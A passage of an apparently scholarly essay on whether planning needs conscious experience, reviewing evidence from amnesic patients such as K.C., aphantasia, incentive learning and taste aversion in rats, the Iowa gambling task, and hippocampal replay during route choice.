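Suddendorf and Corballis limit the hypothesis to flexible behaviour outside an animal's inborn repertoire. They exclude food storing by animals that are full, an apparent counterexample, because they consider it largely instinctive. Young scrub jays, for instance, hide all kinds of objects well before they start retrieving any. To test the hypothesis, an experimenter has to satisfy a need, such as thirst, and then give the animal a chance to prepare for when that need returns. An ape that saves a tool to get grapes later does not pass, because it presumably wants grapes the whole time.

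The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any success could count as a modified instinct. People also have this limitation to some degree, since they buy more treats when they shop hungry.

Tulving's spoon test comes from an Estonian children's story. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014) quotes the story from his 2005 account. A girl dreams of a party where the guests eat chocolate pudding, but she has no spoon and can only watch. The next night she goes to bed holding one. An animal passes an equivalent test if it learns about a problem in one place, later picks out what it needs somewhere else, and brings it back. Tulving said that if an animal passed, he would have to give up the claim that only humans travel mentally in time.

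In one version for children, the child learns that a key of a certain shape opens a box of stickers, and then the key turns out to be broken. After 15 minutes of games in another room, the child chooses one of four keys to take back. The right key was the choice of 65% of four-year-olds and 29% of three-year-olds. Guessing would give 25%. But in a similar task with a treasure chest, three-year-olds did worse as the delay grew from nothing to 30 minutes. Scarf and colleagues think younger children may have the foresight but forget the original problem.

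Both tests can provide evidence of planning, but neither shows that the planner mentally experiences a future event. A girl who knew that guests at this party must bring their own spoons would have taken one to bed even without imagining the party.

### K.C.

K.C. was 30 when he rode his motorcycle off the road near Toronto in 1981. The crash damaged several parts of his brain, including the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus. Tulving, in *Origin of Autonoesis in Episodic Memory*, reports that K.C.'s intelligence and language remained normal. He could play chess and explain the difference between stalactites and stalagmites. He knew his parents owned a summer cottage, could find it on a map, and knew how long the drive took in weekend traffic, but he could not remember any visit.

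K.C. also could not recall his brother's death, or the ten days he and more than 100,000 other people spent away from home after a chemical spill. When Tulving described real events from K.C.'s life to him in full, along with invented ones, none of them felt familiar.

K.C. also could not say what he would do later that day or at any other time in his life. When Tulving asked him to compare the blankness of the past with that of the future, he said they were "the same kind of blankness". Yet he understood clocks and calendars, and with his eyes closed he could describe Toronto's CN Tower from imagination. So he had visual imagery and was plainly conscious, but he could not mentally place himself in a past or future event.

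In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan and colleagues (2012) tested whether K.C.'s inability to mentally travel in time stopped him from taking the future into account. They offered him choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. People usually discount delayed rewards, and psychologists often describe this with the formula V = A / (1 + kD), where V is the reward's present value, A the amount, D the delay and k how steeply the person discounts. For someone with a k of 0.05 per month, $100 in a year is worth 100 / (1 + 0.05 × 12), or $62.50, today. That person would take $70 now over $100 in a year, but would turn down $50 now and wait for the $100.

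K.C. discounted future money systematically, and both his discount rate and his consistency fell within the range seen in healthy people. He could not imagine what he would do with the money or explain why he chose to wait. In *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, Craver and colleagues (2014) argue more broadly that people like K.C. understand time and can make decisions that take the future into account.

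This is strong evidence against the idea that people must pre-experience a reward to wait for it. But the experimenters stated the amounts and delays, so K.C. only had to weigh two outcomes, whereas most planning also requires working out what the outcomes will be.

### Imagining a beach

*Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, a review, describes another patient, D.B., whose memory for events was as bad as K.C.'s and who also could not project himself into the future. H.M., who also had amnesia, reportedly answered "whatever is beneficial" when asked what he would do the next day. The review notes that K.C. and D.B. had such widespread brain damage that it is impossible to say which part of the brain matters for imagining the future.

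In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested patients with damage mainly to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. They gave each patient a short cue, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and asked for a description of the scene. According to *From memory to prospection*, a 2014 review, healthy people described detailed scenes, but some patients could imagine little more than the sky. The patients' scenes lacked spatial coherence, meaning that the fragments they described did not fit together into one place.

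Hassabis and his colleagues proposed that the hippocampus builds coherent scenes, and that remembering, imagining and navigating all use this ability. A rival account holds that imagining the future depends on recombining details of past experiences, which amnesic patients cannot retrieve. The beach task slightly favours the first explanation because it does not require patients to describe anything from their own lives, though people may still build an imaginary beach from beaches they remember.

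Squire and colleagues (2010) reported a contrary result in *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*. Their patients with hippocampal damage had trouble recalling the recent past but described imagined future events in about as much detail as healthy people did. Poor storytelling does not seem to explain the disagreement between studies, because patients who have trouble imagining the future can still tell a detailed story.

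The amount of hippocampus that still works may partly explain why some people with amnesia can imagine scenes. P01, one of the original patients, imagined scenes normally despite dense amnesia and the loss of half the volume of each hippocampus. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, then tested Jon, whose amnesia began in childhood and whose hippocampi were similarly reduced. He imagined experiences as well as healthy people did. In both men, the remaining hippocampal tissue was active during brain scans.

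The evidence is unsettled. *From memory to prospection* cites a study in which a patient called H.C. failed to generate future events, but *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports that she could. People with amnesia from childhood may also have had years to learn other ways of doing such tasks.

Thinking about how things might have gone differently appears to be less vulnerable to hippocampal damage. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) gave patients with damage to both hippocampi two such tasks, neither of which drew on personal memories. The patients could take an episode apart, add new elements, change the order of events and find plausible alternatives about as well as healthy people, but they tended to avoid alternatives that required constructing a spatial scene. People can evidently reason about the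 order and consequences of unreal events without being able to picture them properly.

### A planning task after surgery

Unlike these studies, *Hippocampal contributions to model-based planning and spatial memory* (Vikbladh et al., 2019) measured model-based planning directly, in people whose epilepsy had been treated by removing part of one temporal lobe, including hippocampal tissue.

They used a two-step choice task, which separates planning from habit. In a typical version, a person picks rocket A or rocket B. Rocket A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the purple planet 30% of the time, and rocket B does the reverse. Each planet may then give a reward, and the chance of a reward changes slowly over time.

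Suppose both planets seem to be worth 0.4. The person picks rocket A, happens to land on the purple planet and wins, which raises that planet's estimated value to 0.6. Someone acting on habit is then more likely to pick rocket A again, because it led to a win. Someone who plans calculates that rocket A is now worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and rocket B is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and switches to rocket B.

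The surgical patients relied less on planning than healthy people. This deficit was larger in patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus, even after Vikbladh and colleagues controlled for total lesion size. The patients were also worse at remembering locations. Among healthy people, planning was correlated with one form of memory for places, which suggests that both use the hippocampus.

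The result shows that damage to the hippocampus can impair planning, but not that the impairment comes from losing an experience. Someone can do the two-step task by remembering that rocket B usually goes to the purple planet, without imagining a journey. The hippocampus may store or search the world model, and an inability to imagine scenes may be another effect of the same damage.

### Aphantasia

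Aphantasia is the absence of voluntary visual imagery. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues introduced the name in 2015, in *Lives without imagery*, for people who say they have never had such imagery. Many of them took phrases like "picture a beach" to be figures of speech until they learned, as adults, that other people form visual images. Many also report visual dreams, so their brains can produce visual imagery under some conditions.

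Researchers usually identify aphantasia with a questionnaire that asks people to picture 16 things and rate how vivid each image is. Scores run from 16, for no image at all, to 80. The ratings are self-reports, so two people with similar images might rate them differently. But aphantasia does not involve widespread brain damage or dense amnesia, so it comes closer than K.C.'s case to removing only the experience.

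People with aphantasia have less detailed memories and expectations. In *Memories with a blind mind*, Dawes and colleagues (2022) asked people to describe events from their past and events that might happen to them. Those with aphantasia gave fewer details about both. The gap was largest for new future events and came mainly from missing visual details.

People with aphantasia seem to keep their memory for layout. In *Quantifying aphantasia through drawing*, Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) had people draw rooms from memory. Participants with aphantasia left out more objects and used less colour than others did, but they placed objects just as accurately and added fewer that had not been there.

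Pounder and colleagues (2022) gave 20 people with aphantasia and 20 with ordinary imagery a test closer to planning. Participants saw two arrangements of coloured balls and had to work out, without moving any, how many moves would turn one into the other. The two groups were equally accurate, although their response times differed as the number of moves increased. In mental rotation, where people judge whether shapes at different angles match, only those who reported no imagery at all differed from the others in speed.

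An earlier patient, MX, had suddenly lost his imagery in adulthood. Zeman and colleagues reported in 2010 that he could still do mental rotation accurately. Most people take longer when the angle is greater, as though they were turning the shape in their minds. MX's response times did not show this pattern, which suggests he was solving the task differently.

### Unconscious images or other strategies

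In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, Michel, Morales, Block and Lau (2025) propose instead that some people with aphantasia have visual imagery but are not conscious of it, as with vision in blindsight. This would explain why these people do so well on tasks that seem to need imagery.

Recent brain scans give the idea some support. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a program to identify which pattern a person was trying to imagine, based on activity in the primary visual cortex. It worked equally well for people with and without aphantasia. Cabbai and colleagues (2024) found that activity in this area also carried information about the sounds that blindfolded people with aphantasia were hearing, though they reported no images. But when the same people deliberately tried to form an image, the researchers could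 not identify it from this activity better than chance.

But a program can succeed by detecting any consistent difference in brain activity, including one caused by attending to a location or thinking of a word. A better test of whether the activity amounts to an image is whether it resembles the activity when the person sees the same thing. Chang and colleagues found this resemblance in people with ordinary imagery but not in people with aphantasia, whose signals also appeared on the unexpected side of the brain. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) use its absence to argue against unconscious imagery. People with aphantasia may instead solve the tasks with words, facts or a sense of where things are, all of which could be conscious.

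If unconscious images do the same job as conscious ones, visual simulation works without being experienced, and the rehearsal view is wrong, at least about vision. If people with aphantasia use other conscious strategies, the view only has to allow for non-visual rehearsal. The evidence for unconscious images is still thin, and MX's rotation times fit the second explanation better. Fleming and Michel's reality monitor is compatible with both explanations, because they never expected simulations to usually be conscious.

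### Which planning survives

People can evidently make a sensible choice about the future without imagining themselves in it if someone else supplies the options and outcomes, as Kwan and colleagues did for K.C. They can also work through a series of moves without mental pictures when the starting position is in front of them. A chessboard helps K.C. in the same way, because he can see the current position instead of having to remember it.

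Amnesia and aphantasia can impair the ability to imagine a specific future event from scratch, including who will be there, where everything will be, and what might go wrong. K.C. could not do this at all, some patients with hippocampal damage produce only fragments, and people with aphantasia give less detailed descriptions. This ability could matter for plans that depend on noticing an unexpected detail, such as a guest who will need a spoon. However, most of these studies counted the details in descriptions without checking whether people who gave fewer details made worse plans.

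The amnesic patients lack not only the experience but also memories and some of the ability to construct scenes, and either of these other deficits could explain their difficulties by itself. Aphantasia separates the missing experience from such deficits somewhat better, and in people who have it, planning seems only slightly impaired. This is evidence against the version of the rehearsal view in which planning requires experienced scenes. It is much weaker evidence against Baumeister and Masicampo's version, in which people rehearse largely in sentences, because all of these people can talk to themselves.

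K.C.'s case also limits what experimenters can conclude from patience in other species. He regularly chose more money later over less money now, even though his mind went blank when he tried to think about the next 15 minutes. An animal that passes up a small reward to wait for a larger one may be no more able to imagine its future than he was.

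## Whether imagined outcomes have to be felt to guide choice

A rat with a world model can predict that pressing a lever will bring pellets, and perhaps how many and how soon, but it still does not know whether pellets are worth having. In the planner's formula, r represents this value. It cannot be a fixed property of the pellet, because a pellet is worth much more to a starving rat than to one that has just eaten. The designer of a planning program can write in a reward function, but an animal's values have to change with the needs of its body.

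According to the felt-value view, feeling supplies r. The rat might feel some pleasure or disgust at each imagined outcome while it is choosing, in which case experience is part of planning. Or it might feel something only when it actually eats the food, store the result as a value, and later plan with that value while feeling nothing. Experience would then be part of learning what outcomes are worth, but not part of planning.

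### Working for food one does not want

The psychologist Bernard Balleine found that rats often keep working for food after eating their fill. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets. Half of them had eaten the same pellets before training, when they were not hungry. After training, he let half of each group eat freely, kept the rest hungry, and tested them all without delivering pellets. Full rats pressed less than hungry ones only if they had eaten the pellets when not hungry before training. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues later replicated the finding in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*.

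One possible explanation is that the rat keeps a separate value for pellets in each bodily state. A rat that has eaten pellets only when hungry has a value of, say, 10 for "hungry" and none for "full". When tested full, it uses the hungry value and keeps pressing. A rat that has also eaten pellets when full has a second value, say 2, and uses that instead. Psychologists call acquiring such values incentive learning.

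Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same pattern with drinks. Their 32 rats first tasted a flavoured solution either when thirsty or when they had drunk freely. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for it. In the test, which again delivered nothing, they pressed at these rates:

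| State when first tasting the solution | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The group at 107% did not differ reliably from the two thirsty groups. Once the lever delivered the solution again, the rats that were not thirsty pressed less, relative to their training rates, than the thirsty rats did, whatever their earlier experience. Losing their thirst had made the drink less rewarding, but the rats in the third row had to taste it to learn this.

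In a further experiment, rats could press a lever for one solution or pull a chain for another. They had tasted one solution when thirsty and the other when not thirsty. When tested while not thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the solution they had tasted when not thirsty. A general drop in motivation would have reduced both actions equally, so the rats must have linked each action to its own outcome and that outcome to its value.

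### Illness, watermelon and a drug for nausea

Taste aversion gives a similar result. Dickinson gives an example from a holiday when he was young. He discovered watermelon on a hot day and loved it, then drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next day he still wanted watermelon and went looking for more, and found out only when he bit into it that it now disgusted him.

Balleine and Dickinson found much the same in rats. The rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session, and then an injection of lithium chloride made them ill. As Balleine and colleagues recount, the rats kept pressing in a later test unless they had tasted the sucrose again before it. In the original devaluation test, the experimenters had paired the food with illness several times, so those rats had plenty of chances to taste it after first falling ill.

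Rescorla's rats are an exception, because they avoided an action after the food had been paired with illness once, without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues explain this by how close the action is to the food. They trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose and then made them ill. Illness reduced the second action immediately, but reduced the first only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again. On their account, a Pavlovian process influences the last step before eating, while experienced value controls the earlier steps, which make up most of a plan.

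In *Instrumental outcome devaluation is attenuated by the anti-emetic ondansetron* (1995), Balleine, Garner and Dickinson then tested whether the value changes because of the rat's reaction to the second taste. Rats earned two different drinks with two different actions and then became ill. The experimenters gave them ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, before letting them taste one of the drinks again. In a later test, the rats preferred the action that had earned that drink. Tasting it again had not been enough to put them off, apparently because the drug had kept them from feeling queasy.

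### Pleasure as an interface

Dickinson and Balleine explain these findings with their hedonic interface theory. They think an animal's behaviour depends on two systems that share little information. One responds to the state of the body and to familiar stimuli. The other uses knowledge, such as the fact that a lever brings pellets, to pursue goals, but it cannot directly detect whether the body needs food. When the animal eats, the first system makes the taste pleasant or unpleasant depending on the body's current needs. The animal consciously experiences this pleasure or displeasure, and the second system values the food accordingly. In Dickinson's talk *What's the Point of Pleasure*, as in the joint papers, pleasure is how the two systems communicate.

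This way of controlling behaviour lets a system learn its values and so pursue things its ancestors never met, though it may seem roundabout, since a hungry animal could just want food more. *Interface Problems and the Role of Experience* gives the example of people choosing chemotherapy, which helps them but feels harmful, and avoiding opiates, which feel good but may not help them.

The theory allows that the rat presses the lever to get pellets rather than to feel pleasure, even if it wants the pellets because they have tasted good. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, distinguishes what a desire is about from what sustains it. A parent can want a child to be well without wanting pleasure, even if the desire would fade without pleasure.

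### Whether the rat has to feel anything

The experiments are good evidence that rats learn values from their own reactions to food. Dickinson and Balleine infer that these reactions are consciously felt largely because people in the same position do feel something. Dickinson, for example, felt disgusted by the watermelon and no longer wanted it.

On the rival reading, the process is the same but feeling plays no role in it. Eating produces a signal that depends on the body's needs, and the brain uses it to update a stored value, much as the habitual controller updates its cached values. Ondansetron would have the same effect on this account, because it blocks signals in the nervous system whether or not the rat feels them. Garson admits that his position would be undermined if pleasure and the strengthening of desire were separate effects of a common cause, and so would the idea of a hedonic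 interface.

Some researchers think that the basic evaluation of rewards is unconscious. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure*, distinguish core "liking" reactions, which need not be conscious, from the conscious pleasure that the brain may build out of them. Anselme (2016) also treats both "wanting" and "liking" as unconscious. Rats that like a taste lick their lips, and they do it more when they are hungry. Grill and Norgren (1978) found that rats still make such movements in response to tastes after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the rest of the brain. Few people would expect an isolated brainstem to enjoy a taste, though some theorists would not rule it out.

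Some evidence also comes from people. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to notice and then offered them a drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after the happy faces, but reported no change in how they felt. If their reports are accurate, the faces changed how much they valued the drink without changing how they felt, but a mood questionnaire could easily miss a mild feeling.

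Animals can also revalue something without any new taste of it. In an experiment by Robinson and Berridge, which *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* discusses, rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and they kept away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while craving it. Dickinson and Balleine can answer that approaching a signal belongs to the system that responds to stimuli and does not require a plan. That fits the difference between early and late actions, but it also means that the brain can connect needs with values without an experienced taste.

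### Feeling the future in advance

The rat studies show little about what happens at the moment of choice. Gilbert and Wilson (2007), in *Prospection*, argue that people evaluate a possible future by simulating it and noticing how the simulation makes them feel. Someone who has never lived abroad can imagine a year in Lisbon, feel slightly excited or uneasy, and use that feeling to predict how the year would feel. Gilbert and Wilson call this "prefeeling". Prefeeling would supply r during planning, even for outcomes the person has never experienced.

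Much of the paper is about the errors this produces. Some come from imagining the wrong event. When asked to remember missing a train, people tend to recall an unusually bad occasion, and then expect to be more upset about missing another than they would be. People also imagine the beginning of an event and leave out the rest, so they picture the first week after losing the use of their legs but not the years of getting used to it. In the planner's formula, these are mistakes in s′, and they make the value wrong even when the feeling about the imagined outcome is accurate.

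Other errors come from a person's state while imagining. Hungry people overestimate how much they would enjoy spaghetti for breakfast the next day, while people who have just eaten underestimate how much they would enjoy it for dinner. These errors are to be expected if people judge the value of an imagined meal by what they feel now, because that feeling includes how hungry they are.

But a stored value could produce the same mistake. Adults have eaten spaghetti both hungry and full, so they have a value for it in each state, and they may use the value for today's state when they need the one for tomorrow's. The errors show that forecasts depend on the forecaster's present condition, but not that this happens through conscious experience.

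### A card game

In Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, evaluation also happens at the moment of choice. Damasio proposed that thinking of an option revives the bodily reactions that accompanied similar outcomes in the past, and that these reactions, or markers, steer the decision much as Dennett's bodily filter does. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, may reason well but still make ruinous decisions. Damasio suggested that they had lost these markers.

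The main test is the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, but occasional losses total $1,250 over ten cards, so each card loses $25 on average. Cards in the other two decks pay $50, with losses of $250 over ten cards, so each card gains $25 on average. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, measured how much people sweated before each draw. Before they could explain why, healthy people began to sweat when they were about to draw from the bad decks, and they switched to the good ones. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not sweat in advance and kept choosing badly, even though three of them could say which decks were bad.

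Those three patients seem to have known the outcomes but not cared enough to act on them, as the felt-value view predicts. But a change in sweating is not a feeling, and Damasio allows markers to work unconsciously. If healthy people chose well before they were aware of any reason, the experiment was evidence that people can evaluate options without awareness.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, disputed the claim that unconscious markers had guided people's choices. Bechara and colleagues had asked broad questions, such as what people thought was going on in the game. Maia and McClelland asked people to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. By the time people were choosing well, they could nearly always report knowledge that would justify their choices, so unconscious markers weren't needed to explain them.

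They also offered another explanation for the patients' choices. The bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference for them, which is hard for people with this kind of brain damage. Fellows and Farah (2005) reordered the cards so that the losses came early, and similar patients then did about as well as healthy people. Reordering the cards should not have helped patients who had lost the ability to feel anything about imagined losses.

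### A common currency

The source of r must put all outcomes on one scale, and the physiologist Michel Cabanac argued that pleasure and displeasure provide that scale. *Levels of Valence* describes one of his experiments, in which people walked on a treadmill and rated the discomfort in their chest and legs. Later they could adjust the treadmill's speed or slope, and their choices followed the sum of their earlier ratings.

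But the ratings and choices could both reflect a quantity that people don't feel. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes the idea that people compare options on a single scale of value, and this idea can be stated without mentioning feeling.

Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, review experiments on motivational trade-offs in animals. In one, rats had to cross a tunnel to reach a sweet drink, and they drank more when the tunnel was warmer and the drink sweeter. A rat that is tasting the drink can go by how things feel now. Bumblebees come closer to comparing absent outcomes. They would land on an unpleasantly hot feeder if its sugar was much richer than the sugar at a cooler one, and they had to choose before touching either. Ten bees did the same when the feeders were empty, so they were going by memory.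 But they could have done this using a cached value for each feeder, without simulation. Brown and Birch say it is unclear whether anyone has tested if people can make such trade-offs equally well without conscious experience.

In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy and colleagues give experience a larger role. They argue that feelings first served as rough signals of what was good for the organism and then became goals in their own right. For example, people who parachute off a cliff want the thrill, whether or not it helps them survive. Moncoucy and colleagues concede that unconscious systems could in principle signal value, and base their argument on behaviour that aims at an experience.

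Someone choosing between a parachute jump and an afternoon at home is partly comparing experiences, but it does not follow that they feel those experiences while comparing them. People can know that a jump will be thrilling or that a dental appointment will hurt without feeling the thrill or the pain.

### Planning or learning

Dickinson and Balleine themselves think experience matters mainly for learning what a goal is worth. They hold that the value of a goal begins in felt pleasure but that the stored representation is "affect free". This fits their experiments, in which the rats chose when no food was present and their choices depended on how they had reacted to it on an earlier day. Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, also found that damage to a taste area of the cortex made rats less sensitive to devaluation,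 but only when the test delivered no food. The damage seems to have impaired the rats' memory of what the food was worth.

Moncoucy and colleagues are not sure that the stored value is free of feeling. The rat experiments do not rule out a twinge of disgust at the thought of the sucrose, but their results can be explained without one. K.C.'s choices are also hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that imagined outcomes must be felt to guide choice. He chose sensibly between sums of money although he could not imagine spending them, so he is very unlikely to have been comparing how the imagined purchases felt.

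A direct test would dull people's feelings while they choose, without affecting their knowledge of the options or the values they had already learned. If they still chose well among familiar outcomes, feeling would matter only for learning. A rat choosing between pellets and sugar, for example, has eaten both and can use what it learned then. The case for feeling as part of planning is stronger when a person has no stored value for an outcome, such as the year in Lisbon. Even then, the person might add up stored values for sunshine, loneliness and a new language.

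## Recordings from the brains of rats facing a choice

Rats in mazes sometimes stop at a junction and look one way and then the other before they choose. At other times they run straight through, as if they had already decided. Edward Tolman and other psychologists of the 1930s called the pausing and looking vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to try each path in its head. Redish (2016), in *Vicarious trial and error*, notes that the name implied the rat was "thinking about the future".

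The pausing tends to fade as a route becomes habitual, which fits the idea that it accompanies planning. But a rat that looks left and right may just be looking, or it may be stuck between two habits of about equal strength. Tolman could observe only the head movements, but researchers can now also record the rat's brain activity during the pause and work out which path that activity represents.

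### Reading a path the rat is not on

The method depends on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. One cell may fire near the start of a maze and another halfway down the left arm. Researchers record many of these cells while the rat runs around to learn where each one fires. They can then infer a location from the firing, which they call decoding.

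Suppose one cell fires 10 times per second in the left arm and once per second in the right arm, and another cell does the opposite. In a tenth of a second, the first cell fires once on average if the rat is in the left arm and 0.1 times if it is in the right. Now the rat is standing at the junction, and within a tenth of a second the first cell fires twice while the other stays silent. If spikes occur at random around these averages, this pattern is (1/0.1)², or 100, times as likely for the left arm as for the right. The decoder therefore outputs the left arm, although the rat is still at the junction.

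A decoder will produce a location even from noise. To check for this, researchers scramble the data, for example by swapping the cells' identities, and count how often the scrambled data give an equally orderly result.

Place cells represent distant places in two main ways. The first occurs while a rat moves, when the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second in a pattern called the theta rhythm. Within each cycle of about 125 milliseconds, the cells fire in sequence, starting with those for the rat's current position and continuing to those for places just ahead. According to *Skipping ahead*, these theta sequences are absent on a rat's first trip through a new environment and emerge with experience. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, found that the sequences reach farther ahead when the rat is heading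 to a more distant goal.

When a rat stops to eat or rest, or falls asleep, its hippocampus produces short bursts of very fast activity called sharp-wave ripples. During a ripple, the cells that represent places along a whole path may fire in order within about a tenth of a second. This is called replay, a slightly misleading name because the sequence may run backwards or follow a route the rat has never taken. At 50 centimetres per second, a rat would take two seconds to run a one-metre path that is replayed in a tenth of a second.

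### Sweeps down one arm and then the other

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded neurons in the CA3 region of the hippocampus as rats ran through T-shaped mazes. While a rat was deciding, the location decoded from this activity moved away from the animal, sweeping down one path and then the other. It moved ahead of the rat more often than behind it, which suggests that the activity represented possible routes and not the one the rat had just taken. Similar sweeps occurred when a rat was recovering from a mistake. In his doctoral thesis, Johnson (2008) argues that researchers had mistaken activity like this for noise in the firing of place cells.

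The sweeps look like the neural counterpart of what Tolman saw. They also represent one branch of the tree after another, as one would expect from the planner's formula. But the formula also requires the planner to evaluate each branch and choose accordingly, and for years researchers struggled to show that activity representing distant places predicted what rats did next.

In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (2019; final version 2020), Kay, Chung and colleagues found a faster and more regular alternation. Their rats ran towards a fork and had to remember whether to go left or right. On some approaches, the hippocampus represented the left arm in one theta cycle, the right arm in the next, then the left again, for at least four cycles in a row. In one second of this, it would represent each arm four times. Kay and colleagues found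 141 such periods, and in 93 of them the alternation was more regular than scrambled data would usually produce.

The alternation often occurred at full running speed, so it did not require the rat to stop and look around. Individual cells were most likely to skip every other cycle as the rats approached the fork. The decoded activity did not reliably predict which way the rats would turn, but the alternation could still serve planning, because a planner has to consider the option it rejects.

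A 2025 study by Vollan and colleagues, from the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser, found that theta sequences swing left and right on successive cycles even when rats move about in the open, where there is no fork. These sweeps extended into places the rats had never visited and could not reach, and they continued during REM sleep. The hippocampus may therefore scan its surroundings all the time. At a fork, the scan would fall on the two arms in turn whether or not the rat was comparing them. The rat could still use the scan to choose, but the alternation by itself is weaker evidence that the rat is deliberating than it first appeared.

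### Sequences towards a remembered goal

The best evidence linking replay to planning comes from *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013). Four rats searched an arena two metres square with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat first had to find liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well. It could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed in one place all day but changed location from day to day. For the first 19 trials of a day, each trip home started from a different well, so the rat could not have learned the trip as a habit.

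Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 place cells at once. When the rats paused, the cells often fired in sequences that traced a smooth path across the arena in about 104 milliseconds. Sequences that began away from the home well were more likely to end there than anywhere else. They also matched the route the rat was about to take much better than the route it had just taken, including on the first 19 trials. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the sequences did not simply represent whatever lay in front of them.

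The home well was both the rat's next destination and the place where it had most often found chocolate, so sequences that ended there could reflect memory as well as planning. But when the rat went somewhere else, the sequences matched the route it took, and the home well featured in them less. This is hard to explain as a memory of where the food usually is.

*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, a more recent study, examined the three seconds before animals set off, while they were still standing at the start. Sequences in the hippocampus differed depending on where the animal was about to go. Most earlier experiments used a fixed goal, or goals reached by different routes, which makes it hard to distinguish representing a goal from representing the route to it.

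### Replay that does not match the next choice

The Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021) illustrates the opposing interpretation with a game of hide-and-seek. A parent who wonders whether the children are behind the door again may be planning to look there or remembering looking there last time. The same pattern of place cell activity could reflect either.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, designed a maze to distinguish replay of past experiences from planning. Only one of its eight arms gave a large reward. A rat searched until it found that arm and returned to it until it had earned 4 to 15 rewards, after which the reward moved. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it plenty of time to plan.

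The four rats learned the task well, and between about 35% and 47% of their ripples represented a part of the maze other than the one they were in. But the rats were not detectably more or less likely to visit an arm they had replayed before choosing. They mostly replayed arms that had reliably given rewards in the past, even after the rewards stopped, and arms they had not visited for a while. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories that might otherwise fade.

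Other findings support the same conclusion. Replay happens most often just after a reward, when it frequently retraces the path to the food. It also happens in sleep, when the rat has no choice to make. Researchers first reported it in sleep, as *Is there a pilot in the brain?* recounts, and many took it to be part of how the brain stores long-term memories. But replay can also represent places the rat has never been. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues (2015) let rats see two arms of a maze that they could not yet enter, one of which contained food. During a later rest, the rats' place cells fired in sequences that corresponded to the arm with food.

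Replay and the pausing Tolman described may even be inversely related. Papale, Zielinski and colleagues (2016), in *Interplay between hippocampal sharp wave ripple events and vicarious trial and error*, found that rats that produced more ripples at the feeder paused less at the next choice, and that disrupting the ripples made them pause more. If ripples were the deliberation, it is not obvious why disrupting them at the feeder would make rats look about more at the junction. One explanation is that rats do some of the work of choosing during replay, before they reach the junction.

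The two main experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, a rat had to find a new route almost every time. In the eight-arm maze, it knew every route and had to remember only one fact, which arm currently held the reward. Replay might help a rat work out a path but have little to do with choosing among familiar ones. Gillespie and colleagues also point out that experiments favouring planning had mostly left out the remote or unavailable places needed to test whether replay was selective.

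Experiments that interfere with the hippocampus give only rough evidence about whether replays guide choices. In earlier work that Pfeiffer and Foster cite, cutting off ripples in waking rats with electrical stimulation impaired their memory for what they had just done but not for fixed features of the task. The stimulation cut off every ripple, whatever path it represented, so the experiment could not show that a particular replay guided a particular choice. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus, so at least some flexible navigation doesn't depend on hippocampal sequences.

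### What a replay is worth

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that planning and memory are not really rival explanations. They treat each replayed step as an update to a stored value, like the habitual controller's update but driven by a remembered event instead of a present one, as in the artificial planner Dyna. The brain can run such an update at any time. What matters is which step to replay next, and they derive the answer from how much extra reward the update should bring:

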